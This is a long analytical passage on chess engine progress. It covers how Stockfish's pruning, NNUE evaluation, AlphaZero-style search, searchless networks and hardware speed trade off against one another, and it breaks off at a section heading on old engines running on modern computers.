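An engine that neglects the wrong moves can misjudge a position badly, as happened with a famous puzzle that Gijs van Breukelen composed in 1970. In 1987 the grandmaster James Plaskett showed it to colleagues in a tournament press room in Brussels, and only Mikhail Tal solved it, during a break in the park. Maharaj, Polson and Turk (2021), in *Chess AI*, gave it to Stockfish 14. After 77 seconds, at a stated depth of 30 plies, the engine's evaluation had White almost three pawns behind, and the winning move wasn't among its top five. After 18 minutes, at a depth of 39, it had found the move and its evaluation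 had White four pawns ahead.

The solution includes a bishop check that lets Black take a knight. Because the alternatives left White with more pieces, Stockfish probably placed this move near the end of its list and searched it less deeply. In a corrected version of the puzzle, the forced checkmate is 30 plies long, but the engine found it only at a stated depth of 37.

Maharaj and colleagues add that Stockfish stops applying each kind of pruning once enough depth remains, so a blind spot in its search would only delay it from finding the best line if it had unlimited time. On this puzzle, fourteen times as much searching was enough to reverse the verdict.

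### Why equal depth is not equal strength

Each version of Stockfish since 2018 has tended to skip more positions than the one before. The project measures this with the branching factor, the number that, when raised to the power of the search depth, gives the total number of nodes. The table shows how many nodes, in millions, five versions needed to reach the same depths.

| Depth | Stockfish 10 | Stockfish 12 | Stockfish 15 | Stockfish 17 | Stockfish 18 |
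|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4.2 | 2.2 | 1.5 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 30 | 135 | 41 | 18 | 6.3 | 8.0 |
| 40 | 10,015 | 794 | 181 | 41 | 60 |
| 49 | 120,598 | 21,079 | 3,418 | 357 | 433 |

To reach depth 49, Stockfish 10 needed about 338 times as many nodes as Stockfish 17. The corresponding branching factors are about 1.68 and 1.49, compared with nearly 6 for perfect alpha-beta pruning without any of the riskier methods. The gap in nodes is so large because the small difference in branching factor compounds over 49 plies. Each figure comes from a single search, so the exact ratio means little, and it varies from about 306 at depth 47 to about 404 at depth 48.

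When Stockfish 17 reports depth 49, it has searched most lines far less deeply than that, and less thoroughly than Stockfish 10 would have at the same stated depth, so we can't conclude that it plays like Stockfish 10 on a computer 338 times as fast. Stockfish 18 is stronger than version 17, even though it needs more nodes to reach each depth in the table.

Stockfish's developers also showed that a single version of the engine can vary in strength at the same search depth. Users can ask Stockfish for several best moves instead of one, which makes it examine the alternatives more carefully. In one-minute games, Stockfish 15.1 lost 235 Elo when it had to find its five best moves, because it spent time on moves it would not play. But when the developers fixed the search depth at 18 plies and allowed plenty of time, finding five moves gained it 64 Elo. Both sides used the same evaluation and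 stated depth, so the gain came from skipping fewer moves in the search.

### How NNUE judges a position

The computer scientist Yu Nasu designed NNUE in 2018 for shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. The name is the abbreviation of "efficiently updatable neural network" in reverse. Game programmers had long thought neural networks too slow and inaccurate to be useful, and Plaat recalls that many stubborn students confirmed this in their master's theses.

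Each input to the network is a yes-or-no fact about a king and one other piece, such as "White's king is on e1 and a white pawn is on e2". The king can stand on 64 squares, and so can each of the ten other kinds of piece, counting the two colours separately. With one extra input for each king square, left over from shogi, this makes 64 × 641, or 41,024 inputs. The network has two such sets, one for each king. In 2020, the first layer turned each set into 256 numbers, according to the Chessprogramming wiki.

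Nearly all the inputs are off at any moment. At the start of a game there are 30 pieces besides the kings, so 30 inputs are on in each set, and the program computes each of the 256 numbers by adding up 30 weights. If White then moves the pawn from e2 to e4, one input in each set goes off and another comes on, so the program subtracts one weight from each number and adds another instead of adding up all 30 again. A capture requires one more subtraction. Only a king move requires recomputing a whole set, because every input in the set includes that king's square.

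This suits alpha-beta search well, because it nearly always steps between positions that differ by a single move. The later layers are small and turn the first layer's output into one score. Stockfish could therefore use a network with millions of weights and still run on an ordinary processor. Klein's *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022) compares AlphaZero to the first Benz motor car and NNUE to the Ford Model T, because anyone with a standard computer could use NNUE.

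The network learned to evaluate positions from the results of earlier searches. In the training guide for *Stockfish NNUE*, the project that first brought the network to the engine, users first have Stockfish search many positions to a chosen depth with its old evaluation. Training then adjusts the weights until the network can predict the resulting scores from the position alone. Maharaj and colleagues call the result a "search depth multiplier", because a good prediction gives the engine some of the benefit of a deeper search without the extra computation.

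In Bostrom's terms, then, some of NNUE's quality is stored speed. The developers ran millions of searches once to train the network, and it reuses an approximation of the results in every later game. A network of this size cannot store every result, so it has to generalise from the positions it was trained on. Nobody fully understands what makes good training material. *Study of the Proper NNUE Dataset* (2024) says that advice on the subject is vague and rarely explains why a technique works.

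### Half the speed, 90 Elo stronger

When Stockfish adopted NNUE in August 2020, it kept its alpha-beta search and left the old evaluation available as an option, which made the change close to a controlled experiment. Copeland reported in *Stockfish Absorbs NNUE, Claims 100 Elo Point Improvement* that the network version examined about half as many positions a second. The search hardly changed. The last version with the old evaluation needed 23.5 billion nodes to reach depth 49, and Stockfish 12, the first release with the network, needed 21.1 billion.

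When Stockfish announced the change, it published the results of two large matches between the network and the old evaluation. The table gives those results, with the last two columns calculated from the published counts of wins, draws and losses.

| Conditions | Games | Elo gain | Games drawn | Wins for each loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 s plus 0.1 s a move, one thread | 60,000 | 92.8 | 45% | 2.8 |
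| 20 s plus 0.2 s a move, eight threads | 40,000 | 89.5 | 61% | 4.8 |

Each Elo gain has a margin of error of about 2 points. The draw ceiling also explains why the network's lead was slightly smaller in the second match, where each side had far more computing time. The network won a much larger share of the games that had a winner than it did in the first match, so the advantage of better evaluation grew when both sides could search more.

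A tester relying on a smaller match could easily have missed the gain from NNUE. Before Stockfish officially adopted NNUE, Chess.com ran a 600-game tournament between a Stockfish with NNUE, Stockfish 11 and Leela Chess Zero, and the three engines finished almost level. The hardware let the NNUE version examine more than 50 million positions a second. Draws are common at that speed, and 600 games shared among three engines leave a wide margin of error. Later evidence supports the results of the larger matches. According to the_real_greco, the programmers of Dragon, Igel, Minic and RubiChess all reported large gains when they switched to NNUE.

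These matches show only the combined effect of better judgement and lower speed. The test in which Stockfish's developers switched off the incremental update gives a rough idea of how much the speed mattered. They used a version from August 2023 and games of 60 seconds plus 0.6 seconds a move. Switching off the update left the network's scores unchanged but cut speed by 46 percent, which lowered the engine's strength by 67.6 ± 9.5 Elo.

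A drop of 46 percent is slightly less than one halving, so a full halving would have lowered its rating by about 76 Elo. This is close to the 73 Elo that the old Stockfish gained per doubling of time in games of the same length, even though the two versions used different kinds of evaluation. In ten-second games, the old Stockfish gained 131 Elo per doubling.

We can use these figures to estimate how much the better judgement was worth on its own. In the ten-second match, the network gained 93 Elo even though its slower speed should have lowered its rating by about 130, so at equal node counts it would have led by about 220. The second match gave each side twice the time and eight threads, which is closer to the conditions of the one-minute games. The network gained 89 Elo in that match despite an expected loss of about 75 from its slower speed, so its judgement was worth about 165. These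 estimates combine results from different versions and opening books and could easily be wrong by 20 or 30 points, but they suggest that the better judgement added roughly twice as much Elo as the lost speed took away.

The first official network was worth about as much as a computer 1.6 times as fast in the quick games and 2.3 times as fast in the slower ones. Its net gain in the quick games was 93 Elo, or about 0.7 doublings of speed at 131 Elo per doubling. In the slower games it was 89 Elo, or about 1.2 doublings at 75 Elo each. Buying a faster processor could also have matched the improvement of more than 100 Elo over Stockfish 11, which Copeland described as two years of ordinary progress in about a month.

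The network's advantage also depended on the incremental update. Without it, the engine would have run a further 46 percent slower. That would have lowered its rating by about 116 Elo in the quick games, more than the network gained, and by about 68 Elo in the slower ones, leaving the network only slightly ahead. These figures are rough because the 2023 network was not the same as the 2020 one, but an engine that evaluated positions better could plausibly have lost to one that evaluated them worse for lack of a programming trick.

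The two matches probably understate what the new evaluation could do, because programmers had tuned the rest of the engine to suit the old evaluation. The Stockfish team credited the strength of version 12 to the network and to "associated tuning of the engine as a whole". On the Computer Chess Index (2026) rating list, Stockfish 12 is 168 points above Stockfish 11 in short games, 105 in long games and 90 in very long ones. These leads also include seven months of other improvements.

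### Whether better judgement replaces search

If perfect judgement would make search unnecessary, we might expect better judgement to make extra search less valuable. In a tournament run by Stockfish's developers, versions 7 to 15 all played each other in games of 5 seconds plus 0.05 seconds a move, and each version also took part with 20 percent more time. The table averages the results over three opening books. The last column shows how much each version gained from tables of perfect endgame play in a separate experiment with ten-second games.

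| Version | Elo above Stockfish 7 | Gain from 20% more time | Gain from endgame tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish 7 | 0 | 36 | 15.6 |
| Stockfish 8 | 93 | 37 | 15.8 |
| Stockfish 9 | 139 | 39 | 16.5 |
| Stockfish 10 | 198 | 37 | 16.2 |
| Stockfish 11 | 227 | 42 | 15.8 |
| Stockfish 12 | 415 | 34 | 7.2 |
| Stockfish 13 | 486 | 28 | 11.1 |
| Stockfish 14 | 559 | 27 | 7.3 |
| Stockfish 15 | 614 | 25 | 2.7 |

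The gain from extra time held steady through version 11, then fell by about two fifths between versions 11 and 15. This drop would be expected if the network had replaced some of what search used to do. But extra time still helped a lot, with 20 percent more time adding 25 Elo, which corresponds to about 95 Elo per doubling.

A newer experiment found much less of a decline. The developers gave one copy of each version 20 percent more time than another, and every version from 5 to 17.1 gained between 28 and 39 Elo. Stockfish 5 and Stockfish 17 both gained 31. The older versions' gains have error margins of 8 to 10 points, so a small decline might not show up, but a fall of two fifths would be hard to miss. In the tournament, many of the newest versions' games were wins against much weaker versions, which may have left less room for extra time to help.

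The endgame tables are a clearer example. They list the outcome, under perfect play, of every position with six pieces or fewer. For those positions, an engine with the tables has the perfect judgement that Shannon imagined. For years the tables added about 16 Elo to Stockfish's strength. The gain halved with Stockfish's first neural network and had almost disappeared by version 15. Stockfish 17.1 gained only 1.3 Elo from them, too little to distinguish from zero given the margin of error of 1.5. In that test the engine read the tables from a fast disk instead of memory, which may have slowed it slightly.

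Some of the information in the tables probably passed into the network, which would be another case of earlier work being stored in the network's evaluation. The early training guide has users connect the tables before Stockfish generates its training positions, so searches that reached a simple endgame could return the true result. The network then learned to predict the scores from these searches.

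More search can also replace the same knowledge. The six-piece tables added about 20 Elo to a development version of Stockfish 10 in ten-second games and about 11 in games six times as long. Part of the difference arises because a larger share of the longer games were drawn. The rest suggests that, with more time, the engine could work out some of what it would otherwise have looked up.

In the endgame results, judgement and search replace each other, but in the middlegame they also help each other. Between Stockfish 12 and Stockfish 17, the number of nodes needed to reach depth 49 fell by a factor of 59, while the networks kept improving. A likely reason is that pruning uses scores to decide what to skip, so more trustworthy scores let the developers make the search more selective with less risk. Kominek's finding that newer versions of Stockfish gain more from a doubling at their steepest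 point is consistent with this explanation.

Better programs can also keep their advantage when both sides have more time. Before it adopted the network, the project played 40,000 games between neighbouring versions at each of two time controls. The three steps from Stockfish 7 to Stockfish 10 together gained 225 Elo in ten-second games and 235 in one-minute games. The developers concluded that, contrary to common wisdom, longer games don't always shrink rating differences.

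### Stockfish 18 and 19

Stockfish 18, released on 31 January 2026, added network inputs that show which pieces are under threat. Earlier networks had to infer this from where the pieces stood. The release also refined the search's "correction history", which adjusts the network's scores according to patterns found during the search. For example, if the network keeps overrating a certain kind of position, the search can lower its scores for such positions. Correction history is a small exception to the rule that an engine evaluates a position the same way however long it searches.

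Testers disagree about how much stronger Stockfish 18 is. The project's figure is up to 46 Elo over Stockfish 17. The Computer Chess Index has it ahead by 31 points in short games, 10 in long ones and 27 in very long ones. In SCCT (2026), a hobby tournament, it was only 3 points ahead, with a margin of error of 5, and 73 percent of games were draws. One would expect estimates to differ about this much near the draw ceiling, where engines are so strong that most games are drawn.

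In February 2026, Stockfish (2026) tested a network with 32 units in its second layer instead of 16. The larger layer takes longer to compute but can evaluate positions more accurately. In the short games the new network won 49,649 and lost 49,635, which wasn't enough to pass. In the long games it won 9,833 and lost 9,509, a gain of about 3 Elo, and the developers adopted it. The added accuracy only just made up for the lost speed in the short games but outweighed it in the long ones.

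The project's older tests point to the same explanation. For small speedups, each percent was worth about 2.1 Elo in ten-second games and about 1.4 in one-minute games. A network that slows the engine by a few percent therefore needs a smaller improvement in evaluation to make up for it in longer games. The best balance between speed and quality depends on the time allowed, even for one engine on one machine.

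Stockfish 19 followed later in 2026. It gained up to 44 Elo over version 18 and won more than three pairs of games for every one it lost. Its network has new inputs for pairs of pawns and leaves out some threat inputs that had proved redundant. The developers also dropped a second, smaller network they had added in version 16.1, because it misjudged some positions.

The networks' training has changed more than their basic design. The first networks learned from Stockfish's own searches with the old evaluation, but those for version 19 learned from hundreds of billions of positions scored by Leela Chess Zero. Leela's network is far larger and too slow for Stockfish to run during a game, so Stockfish's network learns from Leela's scores beforehand.

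## Large networks that search little or not at all

Leela Chess Zero, the program that supplied the training scores for Stockfish 19, has a network so large that it can examine only a small share of the positions Stockfish examines. It therefore relies on judging each position better. Its design comes from AlphaZero, which Google's AI company DeepMind announced in December 2017, and Leela began as an open-source attempt to replicate it. A program of this kind can also skip the search entirely and play the move its network ranks first.

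### How AlphaZero chooses a move

For any position, AlphaZero's network produces a policy and a value. The policy gives each legal move a probability, which ranks the moves before any search. The value is a forecast of the result for the player to move, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win.

The program combines the two in a Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of positions one at a time. Each simulation starts from the position on the board and follows moves down the tree until it reaches a position the program hasn't examined yet. The network evaluates that position, and the program adds the result to the running average of every move on the path. In the version that Braun (2026) describes in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, each step down the tree takes the move with the highest total of

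Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n),

where Q is the move's average value so far, P is its probability in the policy and n is the number of times the search has tried it. N counts all visits to the position, and c is a constant, set to 1.5 during training.

Suppose the search has visited a position 100 times. A pawn capture with a probability of 0.5 has had 80 of those visits and averages 0.10, so its total is 0.10 + 1.5 × 0.5 × 10/81, or 0.19. A quiet move with a probability of 0.1 has had five visits and averages 0.05, so its total is 0.05 + 1.5 × 0.1 × 10/6, or 0.30. The next simulation therefore tries the quiet move, although its average value is slightly lower so far. Its bonus shrinks with each visit, so the search keeps choosing it only if its average value rises. When the search ends, the program plays the move with the most visits.

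Alpha-beta search passes the best or worst score up the tree, while AlphaZero averages the scores. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* suggests that averaging suits a large network, which may misjudge some positions badly, because the errors tend to cancel. Alpha-beta search carries the largest errors to the top.

AlphaZero learned by playing itself, starting from random weights and the rules of chess. It ran 800 simulations for each move and recorded how it had divided its visits among the legal moves. Training then adjusted the network to minimise

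(z − v)² − Σ π log p,

plus a small penalty on large weights. Here z is the final result of the game and v is the value the network had forecast. The sum runs over the legal moves, with π as each move's share of the visits and p as its probability in the policy. If the policy gave a move 10 percent and the search gave it 60 percent of the visits, training raises the move's probability. The next search then starts from a better first guess and can improve on it again. AlphaZero repeated this cycle over 44 million games in nine hours.

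### AlphaZero's two matches with Stockfish

DeepMind matched AlphaZero against Stockfish 8 twice. The table compares the conditions and results, with the last two rows calculated from the published scores.

| | 2017 match | 2018 match |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 1 minute a move | 3 hours a game plus 15 s a move |
| Stockfish's processors | 64 threads | 44 cores |
| Stockfish's transposition table | 1 GB | 32 GB |
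| AlphaZero's positions per second | 80,000 | 60,000 |
| Stockfish's positions per second | 70 million | 60 million |
| AlphaZero's wins, draws and losses | 28, 72, 0 | 155, 839, 6 |
| AlphaZero's Elo lead | 100 | 52 |
| Wins for each loss | no losses | 26 |

Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's original programmers, objected to the conditions of the 2017 match in a statement that Pineta reposted in *Reaction from Stockfish Author (statement)*. The fixed time of one minute per move prevented Stockfish from saving time for critical positions. Stockfish also ran with more threads than anyone had properly tested and far too small a transposition table. Mike Klein's *Google's AlphaZero Destroys Stockfish In 100-Game Match* (2017) reports that the grandmasters Hikaru Nakamura and Larry Kaufman also objected to Stockfish's lack of an opening book. Kaufman added that AlphaZero had in effect built its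 own book during training.

The second match resolved most of these objections. According to Pete (2018), in *AlphaZero Crushes Stockfish In New 1,000-Game Match*, Stockfish now had endgame tables as well as the larger transposition table. *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* reports that AlphaZero also beat a newer version of Stockfish and a version with a strong opening book. The smaller Elo lead suggests that the first match's conditions had exaggerated AlphaZero's advantage, but AlphaZero still won 26 games for each one it lost, so it was almost certainly the stronger program.

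AlphaZero also won when it had only a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time and so examined about one ten-thousandth as many positions. Pete reports that Stockfish began to outscore it only when given thirty times as much time. The two engines would therefore have been evenly matched with Stockfish given somewhere between ten and thirty times as much time as AlphaZero.

Romstad's remaining objection was that the programs ran on different kinds of hardware, which no choice of match conditions could settle. AlphaZero used four TPUs, Google's chips for neural networks, which Stockfish can't use. Each TPU ran a network roughly as fast as a Titan V, an expensive graphics card of the time. AlphaZero examined a thousand times fewer positions than Stockfish, but its network did far more arithmetic for each one than Stockfish's old evaluation did, so its total computation was not a thousand times smaller.

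### Leela and Stockfish in 2025 and 2026

Stockfish now gets better results than Leela. In September 2025 it beat Leela by 57.5 to 42.5 in the final of the 28th Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC) (Chessdom's *Stockfish dominates TCEC Superfinal, wins the title for the 18th time*). This is a lead of about 52 Elo, the same as AlphaZero's over Stockfish 8, although TCEC uses openings that often favour one side. Stockfish won 36 games, Leela won 21, and 43 were drawn (*Season 28 superfinal games 91-100, season summary*, 2025). Leela lost one of those games on time in a drawn position, probably because of a bug.

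The match was typical of recent years. *TCEC S29 Superfinal* (Blass, 2026) lists Leela's scores in six consecutive finals against Stockfish, which range from 41.5 to 48 points out of 100. In 2026 Reckless, an alpha-beta engine with a small network like Stockfish's, took Leela's place in the final and lost 59 to 41. Leela had scored 50 percent against Stockfish in the preceding division, but Blass disregards that result because it came from so few games.

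The gap looks much wider on the CCRL rating list. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) gives the ratings for 19 April 2026 as 3652 for Stockfish and 3444 for Leela. With a lead of 208 points, Stockfish would be expected to score about 77 percent against Leela, far more than it did in any of those finals. Hardware probably explains part of the discrepancy, since TCEC provides Leela with powerful graphics processors. Because the two engines divide their work so differently, any ranking of them holds only for the particular machines they run on.

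### Playing without search

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, tested how well a network could play without search. They took 10 million games from the chess site Lichess and had Stockfish 16 score every legal move in every position, with 50 milliseconds for each move, which produced 15.3 billion scores. They then trained a network with 270 million parameters, or adjustable weights, to predict those scores. To choose a move, the network scores each legal move once and plays the one with the highest score.

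The network reached a Lichess blitz rating of 2895 against people, which is grandmaster level, but only 2299 against other programs. Ruoss and colleagues suggest several reasons for the gap. People and programs rarely play each other on Lichess, so the two ratings come from largely separate pools. The network also sometimes failed to finish off a won game, and programs play on in lost positions where people resign. A strong human player who looked at its games found occasional tactical mistakes, which programs may exploit more reliably.

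The player also used some search. If the network gave each of its top five moves a winning chance above 99 percent, the program used Stockfish to confirm this and choose among them. This fixed the problem with won games without affecting the moves that had led to the winning position.

Ruoss and colleagues compared networks with and without search in a tournament where each pair of players played 400 games. The ratings were calculated within this tournament, so they are not directly comparable with ratings from elsewhere.

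| Network | Policy only | Value only | With 400 simulations a move |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1777 | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela (2024) | 2292 | 2418 | 2858 |

The value-only players examine the position after each legal move, which is strictly speaking a one-ply search. Leela's policy without search was only 178 points weaker than AlphaZero with 400 simulations, so Leela's better training had made up for much of the missing search. Adding 400 simulations still made Leela 566 points stronger than its policy alone.

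No direct successor to Ruoss and colleagues' network has a comparable rating. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) describes a newer Leela network, BT4, as playing at grandmaster level from its policy alone. In the paper's own match, BT4 won all five games against a person rated above 2100, which is well below grandmaster level. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) reports a Lichess blitz rating of 1493 for a different searchless network. Only 13 percent of the 55 games behind that rating were against people, so it should be compared with the 2299 that Ruoss and colleagues' network scored against bots, not the 2895 it scored against people.

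A little search helps a good network a great deal. *Latent Planning via Embedding Arithmetic* (Hamara, Hamerly and colleagues, 2025) describes SOLIS, a program that considers only three moves in each position and looks five plies ahead, so it examines at most 364 positions. It scored above 2500 on a scale set by artificially weakened Stockfish. In a match at equal depth, it beat Stockfish by 107.5 to 92.5. Hamara and colleagues stress how few positions SOLIS needs, but it examined fewer than Stockfish only in the shallower matches. At five plies, Stockfish examined 338 positions on average, about as many as SOLIS.

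### A chess program trained for 43 dollars

Braun trained an AlphaZero-style program from random weights in two and a half days on a rented computer with eight graphics cards. The final run cost $43.20 and produced a network with 6.32 million parameters. Braun then measured the network's strength with no search and with four search budgets, in 100-game matches against Stockfish 13 set to fixed numbers of nodes. The table shows the match closest to even for each budget.

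| Searches per move | Rating | Gain | Stockfish 13's nodes per move | Score against Stockfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,658 | – | 1,000 | 44% |
| 100 | 2,456 | 798 | 10,000 | 48% |
| 1,000 | 2,925 | 469 | 50,000 | 45% |
| 10,000 | 3,114 | 189 | 100,000 | 52% |
| 100,000 | 3,251 | 137 | 200,000 | 53% |

The gain from each tenfold increase shrinks steadily. The last one added 137 Elo, or about 41 per doubling, though with 100 games a match, the true gain could be from about 70 to 200 Elo. For the last two rows, Braun also let the program explore several branches at once, which saves time but makes the search slightly less accurate. In a separate test with 1,000 searches, exploring sixteen branches at once lowered the rating by 45 points, so the change probably explains only a small part of the decline.

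The network's advantage per position shrinks even faster. With 100 searches, it nearly matched Stockfish examining a hundred times as many positions, but with 100,000 it was only slightly better than Stockfish examining twice as many. On the scale Braun used, Stockfish 13 gains 130 Elo when it examines 200,000 positions instead of 100,000, about as much as the network gained from its last tenfold increase in searches.

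In 2017, DeepMind found that AlphaZero gained more from extra time than Stockfish 8. The two results don't conflict, because Braun's network is less than a quarter of the size of AlphaZero's and Stockfish 13 is a far better program than Stockfish 8. Together they suggest that neither kind of search always makes better use of extra time.

The comparison also changes when measured in seconds. Braun estimates that 100,000 searches take about 3.5 seconds on one graphics card. At a million positions a second, Stockfish could examine 200,000 positions in about a fifth of a second.

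### Whether a smaller, faster network can catch up

Braun also used positions from the full network's self-play to train a network with 13.4 times fewer parameters, about 470,000. This smaller network was rated 2,697 with 10,000 searches a move and 2,873 with 100,000. The full network was rated 3,114 with only 10,000, so giving the smaller network ten times as many searches did not make up for its size.

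However, a smaller network runs faster, so it can do more searches in the same time. Braun doesn't report the time per search for this network, but did time an earlier one of almost the same size against a teacher 13.2 times larger. In the time the teacher took for 64 searches, the small network completed 186, or 2.9 times as many, and still lost by 166 Elo. It matched the teacher only when given 850 searches, about the number it would have completed if its speed had risen in full proportion to the saving in arithmetic. In practice, much of the time goes on managing the search tree and moving data, which take about as long for a network of any size.

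If the final small network has a similar speed advantage, the full network could complete about 34,000 searches while the small one completed 100,000. Interpolating between Braun's ratings puts the full network about 310 Elo ahead. Even if the small network were 13.4 times as fast, it would still be about 220 Elo behind. To draw level, it would need 60 to 130 times as many searches as the full network, depending on which of the full network's matches we use. So at this level, even a generous estimate of the small network's speed doesn't make up for its size.

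When searches are very short, a small network can nearly match its teacher by searching more. Another of Braun's small networks, with 1.33 million parameters, was 176 Elo behind its teacher when both had 25 searches. It was only 38 behind when it had 58 searches, which took the same amount of computation as the teacher's 25. But when both had 250 searches, the gap grew to 258 Elo. More search increased the better network's advantage, just as longer games increased the time handicap that Stockfish 14 needed against Stockfish 17.

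### Quality as stored search

Braun's training run involved roughly 100 billion searches. At 100,000 searches a move, the finished program would have to play a million moves to do that many in actual games. Like NNUE, the network stores an approximation of that work, in this case in 6.32 million numbers. Ruoss and colleagues' network is an even clearer example, because it learned only from Stockfish's scores, which would have taken a single processor 24 years to compute.

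A faster computer could therefore have produced much of a finished program's quality sooner. AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after four hours of training, a figure Romstad called highly misleading because of the hardware involved. AlphaZero generated its training games on 5,000 TPUs. At the same rate per TPU, the four it used in the match would have needed about seven months. An engine that only searches discards nearly all its results after each move, but a program that trains on its own searches can use the results to improve, and so turn speed into quality.

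The conversion loses some playing strength, though. In a tournament run by Ruoss and colleagues, their network was 412 points below the version of Stockfish that had supplied its training scores, and they concluded that perfect copying was "still beyond reach". The small networks in Braun's tests lost strength too, because they had less room to store what the larger ones had learned.

On the other hand, a network that generalises from its training positions sometimes recognises things that are hard to find by search. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024), by Leela's developers, shows a network correctly judging a fortress, a position in which the weaker side can't make progress but the stronger side can't break through. An engine relying on search alone might have to look a hundred plies ahead to prove the draw, to the point where the fifty-move rule ends the game.

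Some of this generalising may involve looking ahead inside the network, even though the program runs no explicit search. When Ruoss and colleagues gave a smaller network more layers without adding parameters, the share of chess puzzles it solved rose from 55 percent with two layers to 81 percent with sixteen, though not steadily, and then stopped rising. They suggest that successive layers may work through a position in steps, much as a search does.

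Speed also doesn't automatically produce quality. Braun tried a method that gave more searches to contested positions and fewer to easy ones. Its move choices agreed better with those of a much deeper search, yet the networks trained on them were 60 to 100 Elo weaker. An earlier version of the program saved time by searching endgames less and leaving many of them out of the training data. It then lost the ability to win won positions, so more games ran to the maximum length without a result, which gave the network worse results to learn from. Someone had to find and fix such problems, and the $43.20 doesn't include the experiments this required.

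Another 9.2 hours of training raised the network's average rating with 64 searches by only 3 points. Braun expects a large improvement to need a change of method, such as a bigger network, deeper searches during self-play or more new games for each round of training. All three would take more computation, so speed would still help to improve quality, but only after somebody had worked out how to use the extra computation. Researchers have measured the trade-off between training and search during play more directly in Hex, a simpler board game.

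## Old and new programs matched at unequal speeds

If speed can replace quality, an old chess program should be able to match a new one when it gets enough extra time. Testers have tried this with programs written between three and about 25 years apart. The older program needed from about five times to well over a thousand times as much computation to play as well as the newer one, depending on the programs and the length of the games.

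### Christiano's two matches

In July 2021 the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano offered up to $10,000 for a pair of matches that would show where the progress in chess engines had come from. *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* (2021) divides that progress into better software, bigger computers, and software better adapted to bigger computers. Adaptation matters because programmers write for the machines they have. For instance, a pruning method that helps only in deep searches would have been useless on a computer too slow to search deeply.

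The design uses two engines from very different times, each among the best of its day. In one match, the old engine runs on the hardware it was written for, and the tester measures how little computation the new engine needs to beat it. In the other, the new engine runs on modern hardware, and the tester measures how much computation the old engine needs to match it.

Suppose the new engine can win with 1 percent of the old computer's power, while the old engine needs 10,000 times the new engine's computing power to compete at a modern level. Software has then improved a hundredfold at the task the old programmers were working on. The other factor of 100 comes from adaptation, because it appears only when the programs compete at a modern level. If both matches gave a factor of 100, adaptation would have contributed nothing. The contribution of bigger computers is the ratio of the new machine's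 speed to the old one's.

Christiano wanted the new engine to have no more memory than the old machine had. He also wanted to exclude opening books, endgame tables and anything learned from huge numbers of games if producing them took more computation than the old engine's programmers could have used. Otherwise, work that big computers had done in advance, as they did for NNUE, would be counted as human ingenuity.

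### A modern engine on a 1990s desktop

Hippke had already run something close to the old-hardware match. *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020) describes 10,000 simulated matches in which Stockfish 8 played slower copies of itself and a series of older engines. Hippke imitated slow computers by limiting the number of nodes searched, then converted the node counts into MIPS (millions of instructions per second) and the MIPS into calendar years.

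Stockfish 8's rating fell to 2850, about the same as Garry Kasparov's, when it ran at 68 MIPS. A 100 MHz 486 processor, which went on sale in 1994, runs at 70 MIPS. Deep Blue, the IBM supercomputer that beat Kasparov in 1997, had 30 processors and 480 special-purpose chess chips. Hippke concluded that with the software of 2016, an ordinary desktop computer could have beaten the world champion in 1994, three years before Deep Blue did.

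Leela Chess Zero played worse on slow machines, but by less than the size of its network might suggest. It reached a rating of about 3000 with the computing power of a Pentium 200, while Stockfish 8 needed about half that power to reach the same rating. Hippke warned that a real computer of the period might not have had enough memory to run the network. Nobody could have trained such a network in the 1990s, so this result is weak evidence of what programmers of the time could have achieved.

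The weakest part of the experiment is its use of MIPS to match node counts to old computers, because MIPS are a poor guide to how fast a processor runs a chess program. In benchmarks that Hippke later cited, a modern Ryzen processor examined 47 positions a second for each MIPS and a Pentium 150 only 20, so the method made old computers look more than twice as fast as they were.

In *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, Hippke therefore used measured node speeds instead. This moved the date at which Stockfish 8 could have matched Kasparov from 1994 to 1997. Ordinary PC programs reached that level in about 2006, roughly ten years later. Hippke thought the node speeds assigned to years before 2000 could still be wrong by "a factor of a few".

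However, the new date of 1997 is hard to reproduce from the published figures. On Hippke's revised ladder, Stockfish 8 needs about 83,000 nodes a move to reach 2850. A Pentium 75 from 1995, listed at 6,200 positions a second, would search them in 13 seconds. If the 486 searched as many positions a second per MIPS as the Pentium 150, it would take about a minute. A classical game allows around three minutes a move, and the 1997 date would fit a computer that had only about one second. So the original claim about the 486 may well be right for classical games, even though the method behind it was poor.

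Other errors could make Stockfish look stronger or weaker than it would have been on a real 486. It had far more memory in the simulation than a 486 owner would have had. That probably mattered little, because cutting a later version's transposition table to one megabyte lowered its rating by only 48 Elo in one-minute games, where it searched many more nodes than in the simulation. Hippke also ran Stockfish unchanged, and a programmer who adapted it to an old processor might have made it a few times faster.

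Even programmers who had worked on the old machines disagreed about how much slower they were. In *harware vs software advances*, a 2010 TalkChess discussion, Don Dailey, who wrote Komodo, estimated that computers had become about 100 times faster for chess since the mid-1990s. He started from published benmarks in which an old program, Rebel, ran 55 times as fast on a laptop as on a Pentium 90, then roughly doubled that figure to allow for the fastest new processor, counting only one core. Robert Hyatt, who wrote Crafty, estimated 1,000 times, because Crafty had gone from searching 30,000 positions a second to 30 million. Hyatt counted all the cores, and on a single core Crafty's gain was about 167-fold. Dailey conceded that 200 might be closer to the truth, since Rebel's programmer had not written it for modern processors.

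Kasparov's 2850 also comes from games between people, while Stockfish's rating comes from games between programs, but some evidence from human tournaments makes the comparison more believable. Pocket Fritz 4, a program for handheld computers, examined about 20,000 positions a second. *Next Komodo vs. GM handicap match* reports that it played at a level of 2938 against people in a tournament in Buenos Aires. One tournament is a small sample, and the average for versions 3 and 4 was 2814, but a good program on a slow processor still played at about the level of the best human players.

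### Old engines on modern computers

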